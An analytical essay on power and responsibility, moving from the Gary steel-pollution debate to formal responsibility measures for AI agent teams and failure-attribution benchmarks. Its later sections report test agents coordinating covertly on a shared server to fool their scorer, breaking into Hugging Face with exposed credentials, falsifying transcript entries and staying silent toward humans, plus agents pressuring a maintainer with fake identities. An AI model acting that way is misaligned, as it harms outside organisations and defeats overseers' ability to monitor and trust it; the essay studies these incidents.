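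But the definition also credits people with power when they get what they want only because others are kind to them. Suppose a sick child wants snow at Christmas and her neighbours hire a snow machine. Her preference caused the snow, but she could not have got it from neighbours who didn't care about her. The definition excludes coincidence, such as a farmer who wants rain and gets it. As worded, however, it does not require the outcome to match the preference. If a boy always picks the film his sister least wants to see, her preferences cause the choice of film, so by this definition she has power over it.

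Gary's officials may have been a little like the child's neighbours. Bachrach and Baratz describe a sentry who levels his gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder halts because he is afraid of being shot, the threat worked. If he is a soldier who obeys sentries out of duty, the gun made no difference. Similarly, Gary's officials may have feared that U.S. Steel would punish the city, or they may have felt loyal to the company that had built it. In both cases the company's preferences caused the delay. But a new mayor who felt no loyalty could ignore the company's wishes in the second case, while doing so in the first might bring severe punishment on the city.

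The word "potentially" also matters. If nobody at U.S. Steel had cared about smoke controls, its preferences would not have delayed them. Under the weak thesis, Nagel could still say that the company had power, because the city would have held back *if* the company had wanted it to. Without "potentially", the definition would imply that the company lost its power whenever its executives lost interest in smoke controls.

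### Power or luck?

Brian Barry's article "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" helps to distinguish the child from someone who could have insisted on snow. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) sets out his terms. *Luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying. *Decisiveness* is how much that probability rises if you try. An actor's *power* depends on how much opposition she can overcome, so she has more power if she is decisive across a wider range of unfavourable preferences among other people.

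Suppose a strong company and a weak one each want to prevent an ordinance. One town is friendly and mostly agrees with them, while another is hostile and doesn't. The figures are invented.

| Company and town | Chance of success without trying (luck) | Chance if it tries | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, friendly | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Strong, hostile | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Weak, friendly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
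| Weak, hostile | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The strong company is much more decisive in the hostile town, but it has the same power in both towns, because its power depends on how it would do across the whole range of towns. In the friendly town, both companies get their way nine times in ten without doing anything, so someone who studied only that town couldn't tell them apart.

U.S. Steel got what it wanted for years with little or no visible effort. By Barry's definition that looks like luck, but "luck" seems the wrong word if the officials held back because they feared the company. We can tell the two cases apart by imagining that the company could not harm the city but everyone wanted the same things as before. If Gary would then have passed an ordinance, the company had deterrent influence; otherwise it was lucky.

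Keith Dowding extends Barry's idea by arguing that some groups are *systematically lucky*, meaning that their place in society brings them what they want without any effort. For example, governments that must win elections cannot accept the short-term harm of moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists need not intervene to stop them. Dowding adds that politicians may also be afraid that businessmen *will* intervene, which would be deterrence. As a test, he suggests that members of a group that is lucky but not powerful will be unable to respond when someone challenges their interests.

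The end of the Gary story comes close to such a challenge. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to act, and the city passed an ordinance whose content U.S. Steel had influenced. This suggests that under outside pressure the company could shape an ordinance but not prevent one. But Crenson says the company influenced the content without taking any action on it, so we still don't know what would have happened if it had fought.

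Dowding explains the Gary case as a collective action problem among residents. They may have thought they would lose jobs if the air was cleaned up. To have both clean air and jobs, they needed pollution controls throughout the United States, so that no town would be at a disadvantage, and perhaps throughout the world if foreign steelmakers would otherwise undercut American ones. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have been stopping them. Dowding warns against the "blame fallacy" of inferring from some people's lack of power that powerful people must be blocking them.

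Lukes, by contrast, assumes that pollution control did not necessarily mean unemployment. The dispute partly depends on why jobs would have been lost. If the cost of cleaner furnaces would have forced any owner to cut jobs, the market constrained the residents. But they had reason to fear U.S. Steel in particular if only an owner who wanted to punish the city would have made those cuts. Either way, Dowding's explanation seems incomplete, because East Chicago's mills sold steel in the same national market, yet the city acted against pollution thirteen years before Gary. East Chicago had several steel companies, so it may have had less to fear from any one of them.

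Lukes and Haglund object to the idea of systematic luck. They argue that a one-off match between what people want and what they get may be luck, but a match that recurs for generations needs an explanation, and "luck" does not provide one. They point out that capitalists have less power in countries with a Social Democratic history, such as those in Scandinavia, which suggests that politics is part of the explanation. They also think that collective action problems can themselves result from power. American workers may fail to form a union because employers can fire the organisers and face only mild penalties. If one looks only at the workers' failure to organise, the employers seem merely lucky.

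Lukes and Haglund's argument about reputation applies most directly to Gary. Dowding calls reputation an important resource that people sometimes gain through luck. They reply that people develop reputations through what they do and whom they know. A company might win one open fight and then go unchallenged for years, and a study of only those later years would miss the reason. They cite John Gaventa's study of mine-owners and miners in the Appalachians, in which the miners eventually acquiesced after earlier struggles.

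Part of this disagreement is about the word "luck". Dowding says he means something closer to fortune or destiny than to simple chance, so he is not claiming that capitalists prosper by accident. Lukes and Haglund are right that an explanation shouldn't stop at luck. But they still need a distinction like his between luck and power, since they agree that people often fail to get what they want for reasons unrelated to anyone's power. Their own definition, that the powerful are *capable of* affecting other people's interests and responsible for doing so, also relies on what people are able to do.

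### Evidence for power that nobody used

Polsby thought that research like Crenson's faced "truly insuperable obstacles". For every event that happens, there are infinitely many that don't, and a researcher has to decide which of them matter. Polsby was willing to study outcomes that many residents wanted and did not get. He thought the New Haven method would probably detect such outcomes if residents had pursued them openly. He objected to outsiders choosing non-events that the residents did not care about. Raymond Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts that people will demand something and they don't, we cannot tell whether someone's power stopped them or the theory is wrong.

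The comparison with East Chicago is a good answer to Polsby. A similar city next door had passed a pollution ordinance, so Crenson did not just pick one from an infinite list of things that Gary might have done. The comparison between 51 cities also goes some way towards answering Wolfinger. If Gary's residents had simply not minded the smoke, it would not be obvious why concern about pollution was weaker in cities where industry was reputed to be powerful. But as we have seen, people in those cities may have had other reasons to put up with pollution.

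Lukes admits that Gary is an unusually easy case. Hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in not being poisoned, and they would plausibly choose clean air if it didn't cost them their jobs. It is much harder to know what people would have wanted when they seem to accept their position. Lukes suggests watching what they do when an opportunity arises. Members of low castes in India might appear to accept the caste system, but the sociologist M. N. Srinivas found that such castes often rose within a generation or two by adopting the customs of Brahmins, which in theory they were forbidden to do. One could object that people who climb a hierarchy have accepted it, but this is less convincing for the Untouchables who converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which promised them equality. Lukes concedes that such evidence is never conclusive.

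It is also mostly evidence about the people who go without. It may show that something held them back, but not who was able to hold them back. Lukes therefore also requires the researcher to identify a mechanism. In *Lukes on power*, the philosopher Daniel Little complains that Lukes says very little about the social mechanisms that allow some groups to prevail. In Gary, a plausible mechanism is that officials knew how much the city depended on U.S. Steel and expected the company to object.

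If power is an ability, as Morriss argues, several kinds of evidence could show whether U.S. Steel had it. One could ask whether the company had ever punished another city, how many of Gary's workers it employed, and whether similar companies had carried out similar threats. One could also ask well-informed people what they thought the company could do. Their answers need careful interpretation, because Crenson found that a reputation for power can have effects without any acts to support it. Officials who wrongly believed that the company would cut jobs might still have dropped the ordinance. The company would then have been able to delay the ordinance for as long as officials held that belief, even if it could never have cut the jobs.

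Crediting people with power they never use is risky. Some analysts explained the American defeat in Vietnam by saying that the United States had enough power to win but lacked the will to use it. David Baldwin objected that, by this reasoning, no defeat could count against a claim that someone was powerful. Anyone making a claim about U.S. Steel should therefore specify what would have shown it to be wrong. For instance, if cities with powerful-looking industries had taken up the pollution issue as readily as other cities, that would have counted against Crenson's explanation.

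### When resources are good evidence

The number of workers on the company's payroll is a resource, so treating it as a measure of power may look like the vehicle fallacy. Dowding answers that charge by measuring resources relationally. In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, he gives the example of money, which confers more or less power depending on how much other people have. A thousand dollars would make someone influential in a village where nobody else had more than ten, but not in a village of millionaires.

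The same is true of jobs. Suppose that steel mills employ 20,000 people in each of two towns of the same size. In one town a single company employs them all, and in the other, four companies employ 5,000 each. Only the single company can threaten every steelworker's job. If it employed 20,000 people in a city of two million, its threats would worry the mayor much less. So we learn little from the number of its employees until we compare it with the size of the town and the number of other employers.

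Relative amounts are not always enough either, as the American defeat in Vietnam shows. Dowding seems to have more in mind, since he concludes that strategic considerations must be part of the concept of power. In Gary, these would include what the company stood to lose. It could not move its mill, and closing it would have cost a great deal. Officials who realised this might have called the company's bluff, unless they thought it would cut a few thousand jobs rather than all of them.

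If Dowding's measure takes all of this into account, it comes very close to measuring what U.S. Steel was able to do, and he is right that treating the resources as power is then not a fallacy. But the measure requires much more than payroll figures. A researcher would have to find out how easily dismissed workers could get other jobs, how much a partial closure would cost the company, and whether the mayor would have believed a threat of one.

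## Assigning responsibility after a failure in a team of AI agents

In Gary, researchers had to use U.S. Steel's payroll and reputation to judge what the company could do. A team of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as writing code, is much easier to study. Whoever runs the team usually sets each agent's permissions in advance, and the software logs what each agent does. This makes such a team a favorable case for testing whether records of causes can replace statements about power.

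Suppose three agents work on a company's software. A faulty release goes out if agent A writes it and agent B approves it. It also goes out if agent C, which has administrator access, pushes it alone. One day A writes the release, B approves it and C does nothing.

If either A or B had not gone ahead, the release would not have gone out, so each has degree of responsibility 1, and C has 0. But C had the most power. A and B can act in four combinations, and C is critical in the three where they don't both go ahead, so its Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 3/4. A and B each have a measure of 1/4.

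The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, gives a similar ranking. If the agents join a group one at a time, each agent's value here is the fraction of possible orders in which its arrival first enables the group to send the release out. That agent is B when the order is A, B, C, and A when the order is B, A, C. In the other four orders, it is C. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C.

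If A writes nothing the next day and C again does nothing, no release goes out. There is then no failure to assign responsibility for, but all three agents can still do what they could do the day before.

### Games played in steps

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines three kinds of responsibility for an outcome in games where players move in turn and may not know what the others have done. Each kind applies first to groups of players, and only to groups that would no longer qualify if any member were removed.

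- *Forward responsibility*: the group can act together so that the outcome never occurs, whatever everyone else does.
- *Strategic backward responsibility*: the outcome has occurred, and at some point along the way the group could still have guaranteed that it wouldn't. The members must also have known enough between them to do so.
- *Causal backward responsibility*: the outcome has occurred, and the group could have avoided it by following a different strategy while everyone else kept to theirs. What the members knew doesn't matter.

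The Shapley value then gives each player a number under each definition. If players join a group one at a time, the number is the share of possible orders in which the group first contains a responsible subgroup when that player joins.

The faulty release is guaranteed to stay in only if C and either A or B hold back. The groups with forward responsibility are therefore A with C and B with C, and the values are again 1/6 each for A and B and 2/3 for C. Baier and colleagues get the same figures in an example with three prison guards, where two must cooperate to shoot a prisoner and the third can do it alone.

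The strategic backward values depend on the order of moves. Suppose C moved last. Neither A, when it wrote the release, nor B, when it approved it, could have guaranteed alone that nothing would go out, because C might still have pushed it. Each needed C's cooperation to prevent the release, so C gets 2/3 even though it had nothing to do with the release. If C instead moved first, and A and B could see that it had done nothing, either of them could have stopped the release alone. A and B then get 1/2 each, and C gets 0.

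Causal backward responsibility depends on C's strategy. If C would have done nothing whatever the others did, A and B get 1/2 each. But if C had a standing instruction to push any release that the others had not sent by evening, the release would have gone out even if A had refused to write it. C is then again a member of every responsible group, and its value is 2/3.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
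| Penrose-Banzhaf measure | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Forward responsibility | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategic backward, C moves last | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic backward, C moves first and the others see it | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal backward, C would never have pushed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal backward, C would have pushed if the others had not | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

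In the last two rows the agents do the same things, so we could not tell from a log of their actions which row applies.

Chockler and Halpern's method can still give A and B degree 1 in the last row, because it lets us hold fixed the fact that C did nothing. Baier and colleagues distrust a similar step in the case of Suzy and Billy, where Halpern and Pearl hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Baier and colleagues want to compare only decisions, and nobody decided that the rock would not hit. They give both children degree 1/2, arguing that if two assassins fired at the same victim without knowing about each other, we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first.

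Two of the backward measures match the forward one because they depend on what each group could have prevented, which is a matter of power, so the match doesn't clearly support the strong thesis. Baier and colleagues also prove that a group has forward responsibility if and only if it contains a group with strategic backward responsibility in *every* possible run that ends in the outcome, and no smaller group does. One could therefore work out forward responsibility from backward responsibility, but only with the results for every possible failure, including those that never happened.

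### Turns that never came

Early work on backward responsibility in software mostly dealt with *safety* failures, in which a system reaches a state it should never reach. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to other failures. A system may never reach a state it was supposed to reach, or it may stop returning to a state it should keep returning to, as when a server stops answering requests.

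The method starts from one failed run. At every point on the run that doesn't belong to the group under examination, it removes all the options except the one the system took. It then tests whether the group could have made the run succeed. The answer may depend on what happens at points the run never reached. In the *optimistic* version, everyone at those points tries to make the run succeed. In the *pessimistic* version, everyone outside the group tries to make it fail.

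The players in this method are states of the system, but *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) shows how to assign several states to one actor, so we can apply the method to A, B and C. Suppose again that C moves last. In the optimistic version, A could have prevented the faulty release by not writing it, because we assume that C would then have held back. The same is true of B, so the values for A, B and C are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. In the pessimistic version, we assume that C would have pushed the release unless C belongs to the group, which gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

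The optimistic version counts an action that an agent didn't take only if the agent had the chance to take it during the run. C had a turn, but by then it could not stop the release. The pessimistic version also counts what C could have done in turns that never happened.

The extension to other failures changes how C's inaction counts. Suppose the failure is that an urgent security patch never goes out. In each round A can write the patch or pass, and if A passes, C can push it or pass. Both always pass, so B never has anything to approve. In the optimistic version, we assume that B would have approved the patch, so either A or C could have got it out, and they get 1/2 each. In the pessimistic version, A cannot count on B, and the values are 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C. C has the same access as before and again does nothing, but now even the optimistic version gives it a positive score,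 because pushing the patch would have prevented the failure.

Baier and colleagues prefer the Shapley value to Chockler and Halpern's method of finding the smallest set of changes. That method gives a higher score to a state that matters in one small group than to one that matters in hundreds of slightly larger groups. In the three-agent example, A and C together could have guaranteed that no faulty release went out, and so could B and C. If we scored forward responsibility by the size of the smallest such group, all three agents would get 1/2, although C belongs to both pairs.

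The Shapley value may take a great deal of computation, because a team of 30 agents has more than a billion possible groups. When few states in a large model are responsible, the 2025 paper's algorithm can find them several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

### Blame for taking a risk

Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, had climate policy in mind, where nobody knows exactly what a given decision will lead to. Their scores measure how an agent's choices change the probability of a bad outcome. They propose four pairs of forward and backward scores:

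1. *Guaranteed likelihood* is the probability of the bad outcome if everything from now on goes as well as possible. An agent is responsible for raising it.
2. *Worst-case likelihood* is the lowest probability that the agent can guarantee, however badly everyone else behaves. An agent is responsible for raising this.
3. *Risk* is the most that a choice might turn out to have cost. For each way that the others might behave, one compares the best result the agent could have achieved with the best it can still achieve after its choice, and takes the largest difference.
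4. *Negligence* is the risk an agent took minus the smallest risk it could have taken.

The backward score adds up these amounts over the agent's actual choices. In versions 1, 2 and 4, the forward score is the largest amount the agent could add with its next choice. In version 3, the forward score is the agent's greatest possible influence on the probability of the outcome.

Here are the scores for the faulty release, assuming C moves last and cannot see what the others have done. I calculated each forward score at the agent's own turn.

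| Version | Forward: A, B, C | Backward: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guaranteed likelihood | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2. Worst-case likelihood | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3. Risk | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 4. Negligence | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Under version 1, only B is responsible, because the release was not certain until B approved it. Under version 2, neither A nor B is responsible, because C might have pushed the release anyway and the worst case was already as bad as it could be. C alone is not responsible either, although A and C as a pair have a backward score of 1, as do B and C. Under versions 3 and 4, A is responsible for risking that B would approve, and B for risking that C would not have pushed the release itself.

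The last two versions seem the most sensible here, and they clearly distinguish what C might have done from what it did. But they give all three agents the same forward score because each could be decisive in at least one situation, even though C is decisive in three of the four situations and A in only one. The equal scores follow from Heitzig and Hiller's aims, since they chose conditions that rule out dividing a group's responsibility among its members as a power index does.

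They also do not let agents excuse themselves by pointing to what others were likely to do. In a later paper, *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, Hiller and Heitzig (2021) give the example of a firing squad. Each soldier may have good reason to think that another will shoot, but this should not reduce his responsibility for shooting.

Each version has awkward results. Under version 3, an agent can be responsible whatever it does, if every option is risky in some situation. Version 4 avoids this but can excuse too much. If C can see what the others do, A could say that refusing to write the release might have led C to push it. Every choice would then have carried the same risk, so A's negligence is 0. Heitzig and Hiller conclude that no version is clearly the best.

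Unlike the other scores, versions 3 and 4 can show an agent's power through its conduct even when no failure occurs. If A writes the faulty release and B refuses to approve it, nothing goes out, but A still gets a backward score of 1 for the risk it took. However, these versions only show an agent's power if it takes a risk. C could do nothing every day for a year and get 0 each time, even though it could have pushed a faulty release on any of those days.

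### Finding the faulty step in practice

So far we have known every option each agent had, but developers investigating a failed run often have only a long log of messages and actions.

In 2022, Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic studied a setting closer to real work, in which agents act repeatedly under uncertainty and each sees only part of the situation. They applied Halpern and Pearl's theory to it and found that well-known definitions of actual cause can pick out odd causes, so they proposed one that accounts more closely for how agents' actions depend on each other. They also argued that a responsibility score should reflect how many causes an agent takes part in and whether it can manipulate its own score. Their approach still starts from actual causes, which in the three-agent run are the actions of A and B.

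*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether language models could find the cause of a failure by reading the log. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents that were trying to answer questions about the real world. An algorithm assembled all the teams except Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of five agents designed by people.

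Three experts labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the step at which it made its mistake, which took them 84 hours in total. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they label only the earliest. In the three-agent run, A's and B's actions are both decisive, but only A gets the label. This rule is reasonable for deciding where to start looking, but it would be unfair to conclude that B did nothing wrong.

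The definition also assumes that once we correct a mistake, the later steps go right too, much like the optimistic version of backward responsibility. A would get the label even if C had been waiting to push the release. Taken literally, the definition seems to make the first mistake, however minor, decisive in almost any failed run, because correcting it also corrects all the later ones. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistakes.

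The models did poorly. Giving a model the whole log at once worked best for finding the responsible agent, and identified the right one 53.5% of the time. Showing it the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but identified the right one only 14.2% of the time. For the teams that the algorithm had assembled, the step-by-step method was right about 20% of the time, barely better than the 19% expected from picking a step at random. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, the models almost never found the right step.

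Most of these results come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so we can't infer from them how well current models would do. Even with GPT-4o, the results were more useful in aggregate, as all three methods Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent in Magentic-One that made the most decisive mistakes.

In Who&When, the experts could only imagine what would have happened without a mistake. A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, checks this by experiment. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers took successful runs, introduced one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, from 15 kinds of agent software.

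But errors that researchers introduce may be easier to recognise than errors that agents make on their own. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of Who&When Pro, the agent's log contains no reasoning after the faulty step. Choosing the last step that contains reasoning finds the error there 99.7% of the time, so a model could do very well on those runs without understanding what went wrong.

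Other researchers studied only natural failures. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has three people label each of 486 failed runs and uses a label if at least two of them agree. Agreement among the three was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120 steps, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because a failure can have more than one cause. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows more than one step in a run to count as having led to the failure, and also judges a model's reasons for choosing those steps. Under such a rule, both A and B could be labeled. Finding the step also remains harder than finding the agent, as it was for every method tested in *Error-Propagation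 Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which used the original Who&When.

None of this work would flag C. The benchmarks test whether a method can identify the step that led to a failure, and C took no such step. Leaving C out is right for a developer who wants to fix the release, but even a method that scored perfectly on all these benchmarks would not show that C could have sent the release out alone.

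### Counting what an agent can do

*Empowerment* is a measure of capacity that needs no failure and no action. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. If X is what the agent does and Y is the state of the world afterwards, its empowerment is

E = max I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which measures in bits how much we learn about one from seeing the other. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. An agent therefore has high empowerment if it could choose its actions so that the result would tell us a lot about which one it chose. If every action has a fixed result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results.

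In a simple version, C either pushes the release or doesn't, and we look only at whether it goes out. Before A and B approve anything, C can produce either result, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Once they have sent the release out, C can no longer change the result, so its empowerment is 0. In Morriss's terms, these figures measure C's ableness at a given moment.

We can get a more general figure by supposing that A and B each go ahead half the time, independently. The release then goes out a quarter of the time even if C does nothing, so the result is a less reliable sign of what C did, and C's empowerment falls to about 0.56 bits. The same calculation for A, with B and C each going ahead half the time, gives only about 0.05 bits. C ranks above A, as it does on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, and neither figure depends on what happened in any actual run.

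The weakness of empowerment is that it counts every option, however unlikely or trivial. Suppose C can attach any of 1,024 version labels to a release it pushes, and we include the label in the result. C now has 1,025 possible results, and its empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 10, though it poses no greater risk to the company than before. The formula also ignores whether C would ever want to push the release, so an agent that has refused a thousand times gets the same figure as one that is about to do it.

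The first problem is easier to deal with. We can decide in advance which results matter, such as whether a faulty release goes out, and ignore the rest. But someone has to choose those results, and a measure meant to cover everything an agent can do would then cover only the results they thought to include. As for the second problem, a measure of ability shouldn't depend on what the agent wants, though anyone estimating the danger from C would also need to know how likely C is to use its access.

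### Debugging, credit and liability

It is unfair to criticise responsibility scores for failing to measure power if they work well for other purposes. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) suggests that backward measures are mostly useful for inspecting a system after a failure, while forward measures are useful for designing a system. After the faulty release, a developer should look at how A came to write it and why B approved it; restricting C's access would not have prevented that failure.

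Taking away C's administrator access might prevent the next failure, though. If each of the three agents independently goes ahead half the time, a faulty release goes out with probability 5/8. Restricting C reduces this to 1/4, while taking away A's permission to write releases reduces it only to 1/2. A company that relied only on its record of past failures would restrict the wrong agent.

Backward scores seem better than measures of power for assigning credit. Suppose the release had been good and the company wanted to reward the agents or their suppliers. Giving C two-thirds of the reward for having administrator access and not using it would make little sense. If C would have done nothing in any case, the causal backward values divide the reward equally between A and B, which is a reasonable starting point. The company might still want to give A more because writing a release is harder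 than approving one, and none of these scores measures effort.

Liability is more complicated. Baier and colleagues describe work that uses the logs of interacting programs to find the causes of a failure, partly for legal accountability. If different companies supplied the three agents, the suppliers of A and B would be the obvious ones to pay for the damage, and the supplier of C could fairly say that its agent did nothing.

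But if C's administrator access had also allowed it to recall a release before any customer installed it, its failure to recall the faulty release would have been a but-for cause of the damage, with degree of responsibility 1. C's supplier might then have to pay if recalling faulty releases was part of C's job. The log would look the same whether or not C could recall releases, so an investigator would first have to find out what C was able to do, as with the silent officer.

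## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: agents that took part and agents that did not

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had decided in advance what the agents should be allowed to do, but they could do much more. Hundreds of agents took part and many others did not, so the case is a large-scale test of what responsibility scores record about ability.

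### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to exploit a specific weakness in a program. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the test in isolated environments with some safeguards switched off, so that the results would reflect the models' actual capabilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal server. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Agents given such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

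METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did next. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of them found they could leave messages on the software server, and between July 8 and July 13 about 1,200 agents used it as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the program that would score their work.

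On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. Early the next day the same agent found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent confirmed the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds joined in. By July 12 they had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most hoped to learn how the scorer worked because they believed it would read their transcripts to check for cheating, though OpenAI was not running that check.

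METR estimates that about 700 agents took part. An AI model produced this count by reading some 1,300 transcripts. The count includes agents that only helped prepare the attack, for example by searching for credentials.

### A score that shrinks as more agents join

Suppose, for illustration, that any 50 agents would have been enough for the intrusion. It would then have depended on a given participant only if 650 of the other 699 had stayed out, so each participant's degree of responsibility is 1/651.

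| Agents that join | Others that must stay out before one agent is critical | Each participant's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 51 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 50 | 1/51 |
| 700 | 650 | 1/651 |
| 1,200 | 1,150 | 1/1,151 |

The agents in the first and last rows could have exactly the same skills and access. But any agent in the first row could have prevented the intrusion by staying out, whereas with 700 participants, 651 would have had to stay out. The score therefore reflects each agent's ability to prevent the intrusion alone, but it doesn't show what an agent could do to another company next week with 49 others.

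The score also depends heavily on the assumed figure of 50. Each of the 700 agents would have a degree of 1/700 if one could have carried out the intrusion alone, and a degree of 1 if it took all of them. METR thinks that agents on the board reached several milestones in their wider cheating project that even a long-running agent of similar skill probably could not have reached alone, but it adds that judging how hard these were would take further experiments. To calculate the score, we would have to know what smaller groups of agents could have done, and a record of what 700 did together doesn't show this.

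The agents also played different roles. One found the credentials and the first way in, another was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a few coordinated the rest. The agent that found the credentials has a degree of responsibility of 1 if nobody else would have found them, but its degree may be lower for the same discovery if another agent was about to find them.

The agents' silence is even harder to score. None of them alerted a human, and METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. One noted that there was no user to tell. If a single warning would have led OpenAI to stop the test in time, then every agent that knew of the attack and could have sent one has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the intrusion, even if it took no part. If the agents had no way to reach anyone, their silence made no difference.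 METR says that the agents did not look for a way to report what was happening, so their transcripts don't settle which case applies.

### The agents that scored 0

About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, and the great majority of the agents OpenAI launched don't appear to have used the board at all. If we count only participation, agents in both groups have a degree of responsibility of 0. Neither report says that they had the same tools and access as the participants. OpenAI set different limits on how long agents could work, and says the configuration of its test environments could vary with the workload. But METR says that posting on the board required only the minimal permissions needed to install software. Many agents that never used the board could presumably have done so if they had found it.

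METR's figures suggest that most of the 500 had little opportunity to join. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined, so at most 53 of the 500 came from that group. The other 450 or so had either stopped running by then or reached the board later. Since agents that arrived during the attack usually joined quickly, most of the 450 had probably stopped before it started or arrived after it had died down. An agent that has stopped running lacks the ableness to attack anything, however skilled its model is.

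At least one agent had the opportunity to take part but refused after working out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face. It gets a score of 0, the same as an agent that stopped running two days earlier.

The participants also left some of their abilities unused. One obtained a key that it believed would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running servers. It chose not to because of the ethical risks, though it went on using stolen credentials. Another found a way to send email and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. A third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that asked seems to have obeyed. Since nobody deleted the servers or sent the email, these agents can't be scored for those outcomes. Hugging Face would still have good reason to want to know that one of them could have deleted its servers.

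Even the record of what the agents did is not fully reliable. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain false entries, because agents had found a way to make a command appear to have produced a different result. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique but cannot rule out subtler uses, so the transcripts are particularly poor evidence of whether an agent can falsify them.

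### What an agent can do, how often, and what it did once

A smaller incident later the same month helps to distinguish what an agent can do from how likely it is to do it, and from what it did in a single run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* explains that these tests use deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled.

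According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no harm.

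Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, an estimate of propensity averaged over several models. We can't conclude from the number of actions alone that Mythos 5 had the greater propensity, because that number also depends on how many runs each model had and how many actions it took in each. The 10 runs show that agents had the ability to invent people and put pressure on a stranger, but not that they could have got their code accepted, because none did.

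The 112 quiet runs are much weaker evidence about ability. Suppose we initially give a model a 50% chance of being able to take such actions, and a model with that ability takes them in 8% of runs. Every run of a model without the ability is quiet, as are 92% of the runs of a model with it. After one quiet run, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 0.92/(0.92 + 1), or about 48%. Ten quiet runs would reduce it to about 30%. But if a model with the ability takes such actions in only one run in a thousand, ten quiet runs would leave the probability just below 50%.

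Quiet runs are better evidence of a low propensity, but behaviour too rare to appear in them can still matter at a large scale. If all 122 runs had been quiet, the true rate could have been as high as 2.4%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 240 of 10,000 agents would take unsanctioned action.

These calculations assume that runs are independent and conditions stay the same, and neither was true at OpenAI. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed the first way to read Hugging Face's files. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Once the method was on the board, agents could also do something they might not have worked out alone, so their ableness increased along with their propensity.

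An agent's task and budget mattered too. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had longer to work, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on it were among the 198 that no model had solved. An agent with an easy task and a small budget would probably have had an uneventful run, whatever its abilities.

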